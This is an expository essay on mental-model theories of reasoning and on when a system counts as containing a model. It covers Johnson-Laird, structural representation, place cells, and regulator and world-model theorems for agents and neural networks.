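The best-known evidence for the principle of truth comes from *illusory inferences*, problems to which people confidently give the same wrong answer. In one of them, exactly one of these statements about a hand of cards is true:

- It contains a king or an ace, or both.
- It contains a queen or an ace, or both.
- It contains a jack or a ten, or both.

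In an experiment that Johnson-Laird describes, 95 per cent of participants said there could be an ace in the hand. Taken separately, the first and second statements each allow an ace. But the participants were wrong, because an ace would make both statements true, and only one of them is.

To see this, a reasoner has to represent what is false as well as what is true. If the first statement is true, the second is false, so the hand contains neither a queen nor an ace. If the second or third is true, the first is false, so again there is no ace. People who think only about how each statement could be true don't notice that the other statements must then be false, which rules out the ace.

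A computer program that applied Johnson-Laird's principle of truth predicted such errors before anyone had looked for them. People answered correctly 15 per cent of the time on a set of illusory problems, compared with 91 per cent on control problems.

The participants may have misunderstood the puzzle. The control problems show that they could handle its format, but are weaker evidence that they had taken in the words "only one". People should get a control problem right even if they neglect what is false, so someone who overlooked those words might still do well. More than 2,000 people, including experts in reasoning, have tried another illusion that depends on two statements containing "if", and almost all of them made the predicted error. Johnson-Laird grants that it would be risky to rest the case on "if", because its meaning varies, but the card problem doesn't use the word.

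### The case for mental logic

Lance Rips and Martin Braine developed the main theories of mental logic, which hold that people reason with rules that depend only on form. Such rules would easily explain how people who have never studied logic can reason about things they have never come across. The theories also predict that an inference should be harder when its proof has more steps, and some experiments support this.

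People sometimes appear to reason this way. Johnson-Laird describes a study in which participants thought aloud about a box of coloured marbles. The box contains either a blue or a brown marble but not both, either a brown or a white one but not both, and a white one exactly when it contains a red one. Participants had to decide whether a blue marble guaranteed a red one. Most drew a diagram with a row for each possibility, one with blue, white and red and the other with only brown. Others made a chain, in which blue meant no brown, no brown meant white, and white meant red. The chain looks very much like a proof, but Johnson-Laird replies that the number of models affected how hard the problems were, whichever strategy people chose.

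He also thinks that the first step of any mental logic, working out the logical form of the premises, is harder than its supporters admit. In Dickens's *David Copperfield*, Mr Micawber warns that spending sixpence less than an income of twenty pounds brings happiness, and spending sixpence more brings misery. Before applying any rules of logic, a listener has to see that these are opposed cases, which requires doing arithmetic in pre-decimal British money and knowing that nobody is happy and miserable at once.

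Johnson-Laird also questioned where the rules come from. He argued that children could hardly learn logic without already being able to reason, and that calling it innate explains as little as appealing to divine intervention. But his own theory assumes that people understand what a counterexample is, and children must acquire that understanding somehow too.

No single experiment could refute every possible theory of rules. Johnson-Laird concedes that someone might devise a set of rules that fits his results, because a system of rules can in principle carry out any computation. But he claims his own theory is easier to refute, because it predicts that reasoning is harder whenever the premises allow more possibilities.

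### The case for probability

Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater make a different criticism, that logic was the wrong standard to begin with. People are rarely certain of their premises, so they need to know how confident to be in a conclusion. *Paradigms, Possibilities, and Probabilities*, a comment on the theory of mental models, argues for judging inferences by *probabilistic validity*. An inference is probabilistically valid if the doubt about its conclusion can never exceed the combined doubt about its premises. Someone who is 95 per cent sure that the train is late, and 95 per cent sure that the buses are full, should be at least 90 per cent sure that both are true. By this standard, more everyday reasoning looks rational rather than systematically mistaken.

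Johnson-Laird accepts that probabilities influence reasoning, but asks how such an account could explain people's ability to solve Sudoku puzzles, where each step is certain. He adds that people handle probabilities badly. More than 500 of the best high-school graduates in Italy judged explanations for puzzles such as why a gun had failed to fire when someone pulled the trigger. They rated a cause together with its effect, such as "someone emptied the gun and there were no bullets in it", as more probable than either part alone, which is impossible. This is evidence against the idea that people calculate probabilities correctly, but much weaker evidence against the idea that they use rules of thumb suited to an uncertain world, like those Chater and Oaksford proposed for syllogisms in 1999.

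In a 2012 survey, Johnson-Laird and Sangeet Khemlani compared the rival theories with people's answers to all 64 kinds of syllogism and found that none of the theories captured the whole pattern. Anthony (2026) trained a small neural network on the same answers and notes in *AI Mental Models* that the best published simulation based on mental-model theory correlates with those answers at about 0.80.

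The usual explanation of why extra models cause trouble is also incomplete. It is that they overload *working memory*, the store that keeps things in mind while we think. *Schoolchildren's Spatial Reasoning* describes two experiments in which 348 children aged eight to twelve solved problems about the positions of pieces of clothing, some with paper for notes. The children drew the clothes in order without being told to, which fits the theory. But they strongly preferred to consider only one arrangement, even when several were relevant, and limited memory alone could not explain the results. Some may not have thought to look for a second arrangement.

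### The other book called *Mental Models*

A second influential book called *Mental Models*, edited by Dedre Gentner and Albert Stevens, also came out in 1983. Anderson, Howe and Tolmie describe Johnson-Laird's treatment as relatively general, whereas the other book's chapters deal with particular subjects, especially cause and effect in heat, electricity and the motion of falling objects.

In this second sense, a mental model is a person's lasting beliefs about how some device or physical system works. Someone who thinks of electric current as water in a pipe has such a model, and may keep it for life even if it leads them to wrong answers about some circuits. A listener's model of the cup and the jug, by contrast, lasts only as long as the problem. Much of the writing on how people learn to use machines is about the lasting kind.

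The two senses overlap. In 1981 Johnson-Laird suggested that to understand anything, from inflation to a divorce, is to have a "working model" of it, as a clock is a model of the solar system. He gave the example of a television set, pictured as a beam of electrons that magnets steer across the screen. Someone with this picture can explain why a magnet held near the screen distorts the image. But they may imagine each electron as a ball bearing that a magnet pulls off course, without any idea of what magnetism is. That part of the picture imitates the electron's behaviour without explaining it, so one mental model can contain some parts that explain and others that only imitate.

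The difference between lasting and temporary models also applies to neural networks. Any lasting knowledge of the rules of a game has to be in a network's weights, whereas a representation of the current position would have to be in its activations. Finding one would not show that the network has the other.

### The theory in the 2020s

Johnson-Laird and his colleagues have moved further from logic since the 1980s. In the earlier theory, a person who represented everything, including what is false, would accept exactly the inferences that standard logic accepts. Khemlani, Byrne and Johnson-Laird (2018) restated the theory in terms of *epistemic* possibilities, those consistent with what a person knows. In *Models of Possibilities Instead of Logic as the Basis of Human Reasoning*, Johnson-Laird, Byrne and Khemlani (2024) claimed that no standard logic can underlie human reasoning.

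*Mental models explain how people reason about possibilities* (Khemlani, 2024) replaces logical validity with a stricter notion, *necessity*, under which a correct inference refers only to facts or possibilities that the premises also refer to. Logic allows someone to infer from "it is raining" that it is raining or the moon is made of cheese. Under the stricter notion, this inference is incorrect because the premise doesn't refer to the moon. Knowledge can also rule out a possibility before any reasoning starts. For example, someone who knows that Stockholm is in Sweden can conclude from "Jay is in Stockholm or in Sweden" that Jay is in Sweden.

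A computer program called mReasoner implements the theory. One part builds a single model and draws a conclusion from it, and another looks for alternatives and counterexamples. Until recently it worked only from sentences. Khemlani, Bio and Trafton (2026), in *An integrated cognitive model of visuospatial relation tracking*, added a way for it to start from pictures. A neural network finds the objects in an image, and the program puts their names into a grid and drops the rows and columns it doesn't need. This leaves a simple layout much like the ones above, which shows the program that the fork is to the left of the spoon. To test the program, the researchers asked 100 people whether one ball was above, below or to the side of another, and reported a close fit between their answers and the program's. The task was easy, and people were correct 94 per cent of the time, so it tests how the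 program reads a layout and not whether it finds counterexamples.

In this system the neural network only recognises objects, and a hand-written program builds the model. Khemlani and colleagues doubt that networks trained on images and text have an equivalent model, because such networks often fail at simple tasks, such as inferring that B is right of A if A is left of B. *What are mental models?* goes further and says that networks cannot represent negation or "or". It gives no evidence for this, and a network with a few weights can compute both. It is harder to tell whether a large network also represents two alternatives as alternatives, and doing so would require examining its activations.

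### More than one possibility at a time

Under Craik's criterion, a system has a model of a process if something in the system works the way the process does. Johnson-Laird's account adds requirements that come from using a model to reason. The model needs separable parts, so that someone who learns that the plate was really to the right of the jug can move the plate, with the knife in front of it, and leave the other objects where they are. Those objects' relations to the plate then change without further instruction. Kelvin's tide predictor also has separable parts, since its operator can move one pin and leave the rest alone.

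The tide predictor, however, cannot represent two possibilities at once. A listener who doesn't know which side of the cup the plate is on needs two separate models, because a single model with the plate halfway between the two positions would be wrong either way. If a network gives two continuations a probability of one half each, that output alone doesn't show whether it has represented two situations or only learned how often each continuation occurs.

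Reasoners must also be able to revise their models, by dropping one that conflicts with a new fact or building another when a conclusion looks doubtful. The sandpaper robot cannot do this, and the operator had to do it for the tide predictor. Craik's definition does not require revision, so a network could have a model in his sense and still be unable to reason with it as Johnson-Laird describes. People often fall short of that standard too. Most of the adults in Byrne and Johnson-Laird's experiment missed the cases in which nothing followed, and a network that considered only one possibility would make a similar mistake.

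## When does similarity of structure make one thing a model of another?

Craik defined a model by its similar relation-structure, but he gave no test for when two relation-structures are similar. Mathematicians test for an *isomorphism*, a one-to-one pairing that preserves relations. The Cambridge mathematician Max Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, explained the idea using a group of people, some of whom know each other. If we draw a dot for each person and join two dots with a line whenever those two people know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the group. The dots don't have to look like people, and the lines don't have to resemble acquaintance.

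Most useful representations leave things out, so philosophers usually work with a looser notion, *homomorphism*, which also preserves relations but can map several things to the same one. Newman mentions maps of the London Underground that show each station as a single dot. All of a station's halls and passages map to that dot, and the map still shows which stations a tunnel connects.

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, states the condition formally. Let *V* be a relation between parts of a representation, *H* a relation between things in the world, and *f* the mapping that assigns a thing to each part. The structures correspond if, for any two parts *a* and *b*,

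*V*(*a*, *b*) if and only if *H*(*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*))

On a road map, *V* might be "within 5 centimetres of" and *H* "within 5 kilometres of". Shea's mapping goes from the representation to the world, so two parts of the representation can stand for the same thing. The Underground mapping goes from the world to the map, which lets the map leave out detail.

Craik was interested in models that run, so the match also has to last from one moment to the next. Take the 24 hours of the day as the process and the 12 positions of a clock's hour hand as the model. The mapping sends both 11:00 and 23:00 to position 11. Start at 23:00. If an hour passes and we then apply the mapping, midnight goes to position 12. If we apply the mapping first and then move the hand forward one step, it goes from 11 to 12. Both routes give the same answer, and they do so from every starting hour. If *P* moves the process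 on by one step and *M* does the same for the model, then for every state *s*,

*f*(*P*(*s*)) = *M*(*f*(*s*))

A model can leave out a detail only if the rest of the model doesn't depend on it. The clock face doesn't distinguish morning from evening, but the hand's next position depends only on its current one. A model with only two states, "light" from 06:00 until 18:00 and "dark" for the rest of the day, leaves out too much. An hour after 10:00 it is still light, but an hour after 17:00 it is dark, so no single rule for what follows "light" gives both results.

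### Newman's objection

In 1927, Bertrand Russell argued that we can know only the structure of the parts of the world that nobody perceives. Newman objected that we would then know almost nothing about those parts.

Suppose someone claims that a set of things has a certain structure with respect to some relation, but doesn't say which relation. We can draw that structure as dots joined by lines, with one dot for each thing, and define a relation that holds between two things exactly when a line joins their dots. We can do this because a relation in Russell's sense is, in effect, just the set of pairs it holds between. The things now have the required structure, whatever they are. So the claim is true of any set with the right number of members, and we learn only that number from it.

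Newman describes four people in a ring, each of whom knows the two people beside them but not the person opposite. In a different group of four, one person knows the other three, who don't know one another. Four objects in a drawer can match the structure of either group.

| Pair of objects | Relation that matches the ring | Relation that matches the group of strangers |
|---|---|---|
| key and coin | holds | holds |
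| key and stamp | does not hold | holds |
| key and button | holds | holds |
| coin and stamp | holds | does not hold |
| coin and button | does not hold | does not hold |
| stamp and button | holds | does not hold |

The four objects in the drawer form six pairs, and a relation may or may not hold for each pair, so there are 64 such relations. Every possible pattern of acquaintance among four people matches one of them. If matching structure were enough to make one thing a model of another, the drawer would be a model of every such pattern.

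Newman answers the objection that these relations are fictitious, because each is only a list of pairs, by showing that real relations can replace them. If we label the key with a Latin letter and the other objects with Greek ones, the relation "has a label from a different alphabet" is real, though trivial, and holds in exactly the pairs in the last column. Russell would then have to say that only important relations count, but he claimed to know only the world's structure, so he had no way to tell which relations are important.

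Philosophers still disagree about how much this damages Russell's position. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of the objection, only one of which reduces structural knowledge to knowledge of how many things there are. Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, replies that Newman never showed that claims about structure are uninformative. But a brain or a computer is an easier case than Russell's unperceived world, because researchers can examine how it works and find out which relations among its parts affect what happens next.

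### Which relations count?

Many philosophers start from an analogy with maps. Artiga (2026) explains in *Understanding Structural Representations* that maps are undoubtedly representations, and that people find their way by using the correspondence between a map and the ground. If a brain mechanism uses a correspondence in the same way, it has a good claim to be a representation too.

A *structural representation* is usually defined as a set of representations in which a relation among them represents a relation among the things they stand for. Shea traces this definition to Chris Swoyer and William Ramsey, among others. It leaves open what makes the relation represent anything. Someone could write a list of names and announce that larger lettering means a taller person, and the list would fit the definition, but only because of the announcement. Shea wants to explain cases where nobody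 announces a meaning and the correspondence itself helps determine what the parts represent.

Shea counts Robert Cummins, Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie among those who resist the conclusion that more than a bare correspondence is needed. Most others add conditions. Shea requires the correspondence to be *exploitable*, meaning that the system's processing is systematically sensitive to the internal relation and that the corresponding relation in the world matters to the system's task.

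His example of an internal relation that fails is the colour of neurons. Suppose the cells in a rat's brain that respond to particular places happened to be darkest for places near its nest and steadily lighter for places farther away. An anatomist could use the colours as a map, but the rat could not, because no cell in its brain responds to the colour of another.

A less fanciful case is the visual cortex, where neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring areas of the visual field. Maley's *Structural and Analog Representation* uses this as a simple example of structural representation. Shea is more cautious because neuroscientists dispute whether later processing is sensitive to where the neurons are. If it responds only to how they are connected, their layout goes unused, like the colours.

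The internal relation must also be more than a by-product of how the system reacts. Randy Gallistel, a psychologist who based representation on isomorphism, accepted correspondences that exist only through an "interpretive code", such as the one between masses and written numerals. Shea thinks this would admit something close to a lookup table. A device might store a reaction to each of a hundred arbitrary symbols. We could call two symbols "close" whenever the device reacts to them similarly, and closeness might then match distances in the world. But the device would not be using closeness to work out its reactions, since we defined closeness from those reactions.

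### Success and error

A toy car that Cummins invented shows what it means to use a correspondence. The car steers by a pin that sits in a slit in a card. As the car moves, its wheels pull the card past the pin, so the car turns right wherever the slit bends right. It has no sensors for the walls, but if it starts in the right place in a maze whose turns match the slit, it gets through without touching them.

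Changing the colour of the card makes no difference, but a card with a different slit sends the car into a wall. Shea adds that reaching the end has to be the car's task, for instance because someone designed it to do that. He also points out that the car exploits the spatial relations on the card in this way only because it has to work out its position from its starting point and the distance it has travelled, rather than constantly detecting where it is.

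In *Structural representations*, Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017) turn this into a causal test. They treat the degree of similarity between a representation and its target as one variable and the system's success at its task as another. Similarity causes success if changing the similarity, and nothing else that affects success, would change how well the system does. To test the car, an experimenter could cut a series of cards with larger and larger errors and count the collisions.

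They admit that more similarity isn't always better. A map that showed every paving stone would take too long to use, and a statistical model that fits its data too closely predicts new cases badly. They therefore expect success to rise with similarity only within a certain range. If an experiment improved a match without improving performance, the similarity might be outside that range, so the result would not by itself show that the system does not use the match.

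A structure may match several things at once, so the test also has to identify which one it models. Shea imagines a rat whose brain connections match differences in light intensity better than they match distances. Distances would still explain how the rat finds food, and light intensity would matter only because it varied with distance. Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, raises the same problem for language models.

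The task also makes error possible, because it helps determine what a structure represents independently of what the structure matches best. If a structure always represented its best match, it could never be wrong, since a bad map of Leeds would just be a better map of somewhere else. A card is the wrong one for this maze because this is the maze the car has to get through. Shea looks for the correspondence whose accuracy most directly affects the chance of success, which need not be a perfect match or the most accurate one.

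### Place cells

The standard example of an exploited correspondence in the brain comes from *place cells*, neurons in the rat hippocampus that each fire when the rat is in a particular part of its surroundings. One might fire only in the top right corner of a square arena and another only halfway down the left side. Shea reproduces recordings from 32 place cells in one arena, each with its own firing area.

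These cells form a map through *co-activation*, the tendency of one cell to set off another. As the rat explores, cells for neighbouring places fire in quick succession and become linked, so the links come to correspond to nearness. The cells' preferences alone don't make a map, because they indicate where the rat is without relating one place to another. The cells' positions in the brain don't provide that relation either, since they aren't arranged like the places in the arena.

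When the rat rests or sleeps, the cells can fire independently of its current position. Sometimes they fire in the order of a route the rat has taken, which neuroscientists call *replay*. They also fire in the order of a route it is about to take, which is called *preplay*. These routes lead to places where the rat has found food or seen someone put it.

Suppose the cells for one route to the food fire in four steps and those for another route in seven. A rat that chose the shorter sequence would usually take the shorter path. Shea thinks the evidence suggests that rats plan with preplay, but he offers this way of choosing as a simplification, and most of the models he cites search many routes at once. If rats do choose in roughly this way, place cells meet each of the conditions so far, because the links are causal, the search depends on them, and a false link between distant places should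 lead the rat to plan a route that doesn't exist.

The sequences also show *offline use*, which means running a representation forward without current input from the thing it represents. Cummins's car can't do this, because its card moves only when its wheels turn, and Longuet-Higgins's sandpaper robot couldn't either. Shea's definition doesn't require offline use, so the card can still be a structural representation. But Craik wanted models that let an animal try out alternatives, which requires offline use.

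People seem able to do the same with causes. Quentin Huys and colleagues had people move among six boxes by pressing a left or right button, and each press won or lost money. The participants never saw the layout and had to learn it by trial and error. Their choices suggested that they evaluated whole sequences of presses before making the first one, but gave up on any sequence that began with a large loss. From one box, for example, they tended to miss a route that lost 70 pence at the first press but ended 50 pence up. This mistake comes from searching ahead, and someone who had only formed habits would have no reason to make it. Shea thinks the brain might search ahead using states that trigger one another in the same order as the boxes, but calls this only a possible explanation because the neural details are missing.

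### Is a structural representation just an elaborate detector?

A detector, or indicator, is a state that occurs with some condition in the world, as the sound of a smoke alarm occurs with smoke. Ramsey argued that detectors are merely links in a chain of causes, so calling them representations adds nothing. He viewed structural representations more favorably, but used them to argue against the view that cognition depends on representation. According to Morgan (2013), his reason was that the classical theories that posited structural representations were giving way to newer ones. Morgan questioned the contrast between the two kinds, arguing that structural representations work in the same way as detectors.

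In *Structural and indicator representations*, Nirshberg and Shapiro (2020) argue that the two kinds of representation differ only in degree. Defenders of structural representations claim that these are better at explaining how a representation's content (what it is about) can affect behaviour, and that they make that content more definite. Nirshberg and Shapiro argue that indicator representations do both equally well.

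They seem to be right about causes. A hiker with an accurate map will get lost if a landslide moves the path, even though the map hasn't changed, so the hiker's success depends on the map matching the terrain, not only on the map itself. But a smoke alarm also becomes useless if fires in the house stop producing smoke, even though the alarm hasn't changed. As for definiteness, Shea uses a system's task to narrow down what both kinds of representation stand for, which suggests that both need the same constraint.

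A thermometer is an intermediate case. A higher column means a higher temperature, so the order of its states matches the order of temperatures. Maley lists the thermometer among simple, "one-dimensional" analog representations and argues, in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, that structural representations are nothing more than analog ones, which would make a thermometer and a map the same kind of representation.

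Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply that a map, unlike a detector, needs similarity of structure to work. They add that a detector only reacts, whereas a structural representation is controlled from inside the system. Shea uses the honeybee's dance, which directs other bees to nectar, to show what a structural representation requires. Different dances indicate different directions in an orderly way, but a bee responds to one dance at a time and doesn't compare it with others. In a structural representation, the system uses several parts together on one occasion, as the rat uses a sequence of place cells.

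He adds that an animal could exploit a structure in its brain even if that structure doesn't detect or indicate anything, though the example is only a thought experiment. If the brain had a cycle of ten states that happened to match ten stages in a plant's yearly growth, the animal could use the quick cycle to compare the lengths of the slow stages, even if the plant had never influenced the cycle.

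The difference may be one of degree, since a system can use more or less structure. But it matters a great deal here, because a thermometer cannot be used to predict what would happen if someone opened a window.

Other critics doubt that brains contain structural representations at all, though Facchin observes that the idea is increasingly attractive to philosophers of cognitive science. Sceptics have examined single neurons, maps of neurons and the spaces of possible activity patterns, and argued that none meets the standard conditions. This seriously challenges anyone who treats activity as a representation whenever it resembles its object. If the planning hypothesis is correct, place cells are easier to defend as structural representations, because the case for them rests on the links between cells and on how the rat uses those links.

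### Does the predictive brain vindicate Craik?

Predictive-processing theories hold that the brain constantly predicts the signals from its senses and uses its prediction errors to revise its estimate of what is causing those signals. To do this, it needs a *generative model*, which predicts the signals that possible causes would produce. For example, if someone sees a shadow on a wall, a generative model would predict the shadow from guesses about the lamp and the object in front of it. If the real shadow is longer than predicted, the brain might lower its estimate of the lamp's height.

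Daniel Williams argues that this research supports Craik. On his account, generative models in the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, share the structure of the causes and statistical regularities in the body and its surroundings. Our abilities depend on prediction, which in turn depends on how accurately these models match the world.

The weak point is the step from prediction to a model whose structure matches the world's. A system can reduce its errors just by learning which signals tend to occur together, and Williams himself doesn't count that as having a model, as his example of the dog and the bell showed. Ecological psychologists and enactivists, who try to explain behaviour with few or no representations, can accept that the brain becomes good at anticipating its input without accepting that the brain's structure mirrors anything.

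Evidence that the brain minimises prediction error therefore supports Craik's claim that thought serves prediction, but not yet his claim that it does so by using models. Supporting the second claim would take evidence like that from place cells. In the shadow example, one internal state would have to stand for the lamp and another for the object, and each would have to affect the predicted shadow as the real thing affects the real shadow. Many predictive-processing theories describe the brain in this way, but whether neurons really represent each cause separately is an empirical question.

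### Can numbers in a computer be a working model?

Craik's definition requires a model to be a physical or chemical system, and his examples are made of metal, wire and water. An artificial neural network usually consists of numbers in a computer. Someone might object that the network only describes a process, as an equation on a blackboard does, and does not work the way the process does.

Physical likeness can't be the criterion, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* notes that a swinging pendulum and an oscillating electric circuit fit the same equation, although nothing swings in the circuit. Physical likeness doesn't make a model easy to interpret either. Engineers who tow a 1:100 model of a ship can't multiply its water resistance by 100 to get the real ship's, because the relationship between the two is much more complicated.

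The way computers store numbers poses a harder problem. The column in a liquid thermometer gets longer as the temperature rises. The simplest binary code, however, stores three as 0011, four as 0100 and seven as 0111, so the code for three differs from the code for four in three digits but from the code for seven in only one. Similar numbers therefore don't always have similar physical patterns. If structural representations are analog, as Maley argues, the analog quantity isn't in the stored digits. "One more than" might even seem to be the kind of relation that Shea rejects in Gallistel's work, because it holds between the patterns only under a code that interprets them as numbers.

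One of Shea's own examples suggests an answer. The words "one", "two" and "three" are arbitrary sounds, and at first their order means nothing to a child. Once the child has learned to recite them, each word tends to bring the next to mind, and the child can use this relation to count. Similarly, a computer's adding circuits turn the pattern for three into the pattern for four, and the pattern for four into that for five, by the same procedure whatever the numbers stand for. The relation is then causal and available to many different calculations, unlike the hundred separate reactions in a lookup table.

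A running computer can therefore meet Craik's physical requirement if its states produce one another in the same pattern as the states of the process do. A file of weights on a disk can't, just as a blueprint of Kelvin's machine can't draw a tide curve. The two-weight network that forecast a rolling ball meets the requirement in a very small way, through its activation *h*.

Whether larger networks develop such structures probably depends on the task. Townsend (2023) compared simple networks trained separately on the same kinds of problem. In those that recognised faces, the relations between categories differed across networks and sometimes did not reflect any facial similarity that people would recognise. Networks that classified colours developed much more consistent structures. A match in one network may therefore be an accident of its training, but an accident is less likely if the same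 match appears in other networks.

### The conditions for a trained network

These requirements turn the structural criterion into six conditions. The last goes beyond Craik's definition and is based on what he thought models were for.

- There is a homomorphism between specified relations in the network and specified relations in the process. Researchers have to say which relations they mean, because some relation or other will always fit.
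- The internal relations are causal, so that some states of the network produce or alter others in a way that parallels the process. Relations that exist only in an observer's way of grouping the activations don't count.
- Later processing is systematically sensitive to these relations. An intervention that changes them should change the output in the way the corresponding change in the world would.
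- The network's success depends on the degree of match, and on a match with the process itself rather than with something that merely varies with it.
- The network can misrepresent the process, and the mismatch explains the mistakes that follow.
- The network can use the structure offline, running it forward to states that its current input does not supply, including the results of actions that nobody has taken.

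## Does a system that predicts or controls well have to contain a model?

Some tasks can be done perfectly with a list of stored answers, which suggests that a system can predict or control well without containing a model. Each of the nine squares in tic-tac-toe is empty or holds an X or an O, so there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements of the board. Someone could work out a best move for each one and store the list on a memory chip. A program that looked up its moves in the list would never lose, although nothing in it represents a line of three or a threat to complete one.

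Such tables soon get too big to build. A table that predicts the next symbol in a string of zeros and ones from the previous 20 needs 1,048,576 rows, and each additional input symbol doubles the number. So a network that handles long inputs is probably not a lookup table. But it may not contain a model either, since a bag of heuristics can also take up less space than a table.

Brooks, the roboticist who gave up on internal models, had another reason for answering no. According to *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), he proposed in "Intelligence without representation" (1991) that all intelligent behaviour can come from systems that keep sensing and reacting. For example, a robot can go round any room without a map by turning towards the wall when its sensor reading gets weak and away when the reading gets strong, because the wall is always there to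 be sensed. If someone moves a cabinet, this robot has no map to update, whereas a robot with an old map might drive into the cabinet. Brooks thought that explicit representations "simply get in the way", according to Quanta Magazine.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that research on artificial life has produced many systems that do their tasks with no apparent model. Richens and colleagues accept that agents trained without an explicit model now do well on a wide range of tasks, but they also cite growing evidence that such agents learn implicit models.

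The wall-following robot doesn't need a map to follow walls because its sensors supply the information it needs at each moment, but without a map it could not take the shortest way back to a charger two rooms away. Several theorems are meant to show that a system must contain a model if its task is demanding enough or if it performs the task well enough.

### Every good regulator

People had often suggested that the brain might work by building models. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that the brain has to build them.

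Conant and Ashby describe regulation in terms of events in the system (*S*), events in the regulator (*R*) and the outcomes that these produce together (*Z*). When a hunter fires at a pheasant, *S* includes the bird's flight, *R* is what happens in the hunter's brain, and *Z* is a hit or a miss. They assume that each event in *S* has a fixed probability and that the regulator's response can depend on *S* in any way. A regulator is optimal if it makes the *entropy* of the outcomes as low as possible. Entropy measures how varied the outcomes are, and it is zero when the outcome is always the same.

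According to the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator responds to each event in *S* with a single event in *R*. Its actions are therefore a mapping of the system's events, and Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model in that sense.

A greenhouse illustrates the proof. On warm days it reaches 20 degrees without heating. One day in three is cold, and it then reaches 20 degrees with the heater on but only 12 with it off. If the regulator turns the heater on at random half the time on cold days, the greenhouse reaches only 12 degrees on one day in six, and the entropy of the temperature is 0.65 bits. If the regulator always uses the heater on cold days, the entropy is zero. In general, a regulator that gets different outcomes from the same event in *S* can lower the entropy by favouring whichever outcome is already more common. An optimal regulator therefore gets only one outcome from each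 event. It might still alternate between two actions that produce this outcome, such as using an electric heater or a gas one. Always using the same one does not change the entropy, and it makes the regulator a mapping from events to actions.

Virgo and colleagues point out that this is weaker than the claim in the title of Conant and Ashby's paper, because the regulator that alternates between heaters is just as good. Conant and Ashby had acknowledged such regulators but called them "unnecessarily complex".

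A more serious problem is that the mapping can be trivial. If the greenhouse is so well insulated that keeping the vent shut gives 20 degrees in any weather, the simplest optimal regulator keeps it shut every day. Richens and colleagues object that mapping every kind of weather to the same action is no evidence of a model. Low entropy also doesn't mean success, since a regulator that froze the seedlings every night would also give an entropy of zero. The theorem doesn't rule out a lookup table, because a list of weather conditions with an action beside each one is a mapping too. Li and colleagues doubt that the theorem helps with neural networks, because its premises are unlikely to hold in realistic settings.

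Conant and Ashby knew that a lot depended on definitions, and remarked that it might seem possible to make "practically any assertion one likes" and then adjust the definitions until it was true. They argued that their result is stronger when the regulator detects the cause of a disturbance directly, as a cow's skin detects cold air before its blood cools. The regulator and the system then respond to the same input, and the mapping connects their responses, but that mapping can also be trivial.

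Virgo and colleagues offer a replacement theorem. An observer first decides which joint states of an agent and its environment count as good. The agent is a good regulator if, from some starting points, the two stay in good states for ever. If it is, the observer can interpret its internal states as beliefs about which states of the environment are still possible, and these beliefs change consistently as the agent receives new input. The theorem applies to a thermostat as well as to an animal regulating its temperature. However, different observers may attribute different beliefs to the same system, and the beliefs may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues emphasise that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real, but the structural criterion also requires the system itself to use them.

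### Controllers that oscillate with the tide

Control engineers have a related result called the *internal model principle*, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976. Suppose a pump has to keep the water level in a dock constant while the sea outside rises and falls with the main lunar tide. The pump's controller receives only the error, the difference between the actual level and the desired one. Once the controller is working perfectly, the error stays at zero and gives it no further information about the tide. Yet the pump still has to speed up and slow down every 12.42 hours. The controller has to generate that rhythm itself, so it needs a part that keeps oscillating with the same period.

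The standard version of the principle assumes that both the controlled system and the source of the disturbance are linear, which means roughly that effects add up and scale in proportion to their causes. It also requires the error to shrink to zero, even if the controlled system's properties change slightly. Such a controller must use feedback from the error, and its feedback loop must contain a copy of the dynamics that generate the disturbance. Without the requirement about slight changes, the copy would not always be necessary. A controller that measured the sea directly could cancel the tide without an oscillator, but only if its settings matched the pump exactly. If the pump wore slightly, an error would remain, and nothing would correct it.

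This principle does apply to a controller's inner workings, not just its actions, but the copy it requires may be small. The oscillator shares the tide's period, like a gear in Kelvin's tide predictor, but it contains nothing about the moon, and it would cancel any other disturbance with the same period just as well. A controller that is allowed to leave a small error doesn't need the oscillator and could just pump harder the further the water was from the right level.

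Virgo and colleagues say that attempts to generalise such results often need strong assumptions. For example, *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Capucci and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the controller can fully observe what it controls.

### Agents that pursue many goals

More recent theorems are about agents that have to cope with many situations. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider changes in the agent's surroundings. For example, someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can normally rely on either the sky or a barometer. If the barometer's needle jams, a person who knows that the weather moves the needle, and not the reverse, will rely on the sky.

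The theorem applies to an agent whose *regret*, its shortfall from the best possible performance, stays below some limit across a large set of such changes. This agent must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data, and the model is exact if the agent is optimal. Researchers already knew that a causal model is enough to find good policies after a change. Richens and Everitt proved the converse by showing how to work out the causal model from the agent's choices under different changes. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that only has to handle a few kinds of change.

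In 2025, Richens and colleagues kept the environment fixed and varied the goals. They assumed that the environment has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and that the probabilities of moving between them never change. The agent always sees the current state and has at least two actions available. It receives goals made up of steps, such as cleaning the kitchen, then the living room, then returning to the charger, and the number of steps is the goal's *depth*. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance.

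By a world model they mean estimates of the probability *P* that a given action in one state leads to another state. They prove that anyone can calculate such estimates from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

If *P* is 0.5 and the agent is perfect, the error is at most 0.1 at depth 51 and 0.01 at depth 5,001. For rare events, the error can be much larger relative to *P*. If *P* is 0.01, the estimate could be off by 0.02 at depth 51, which is twice *P*.

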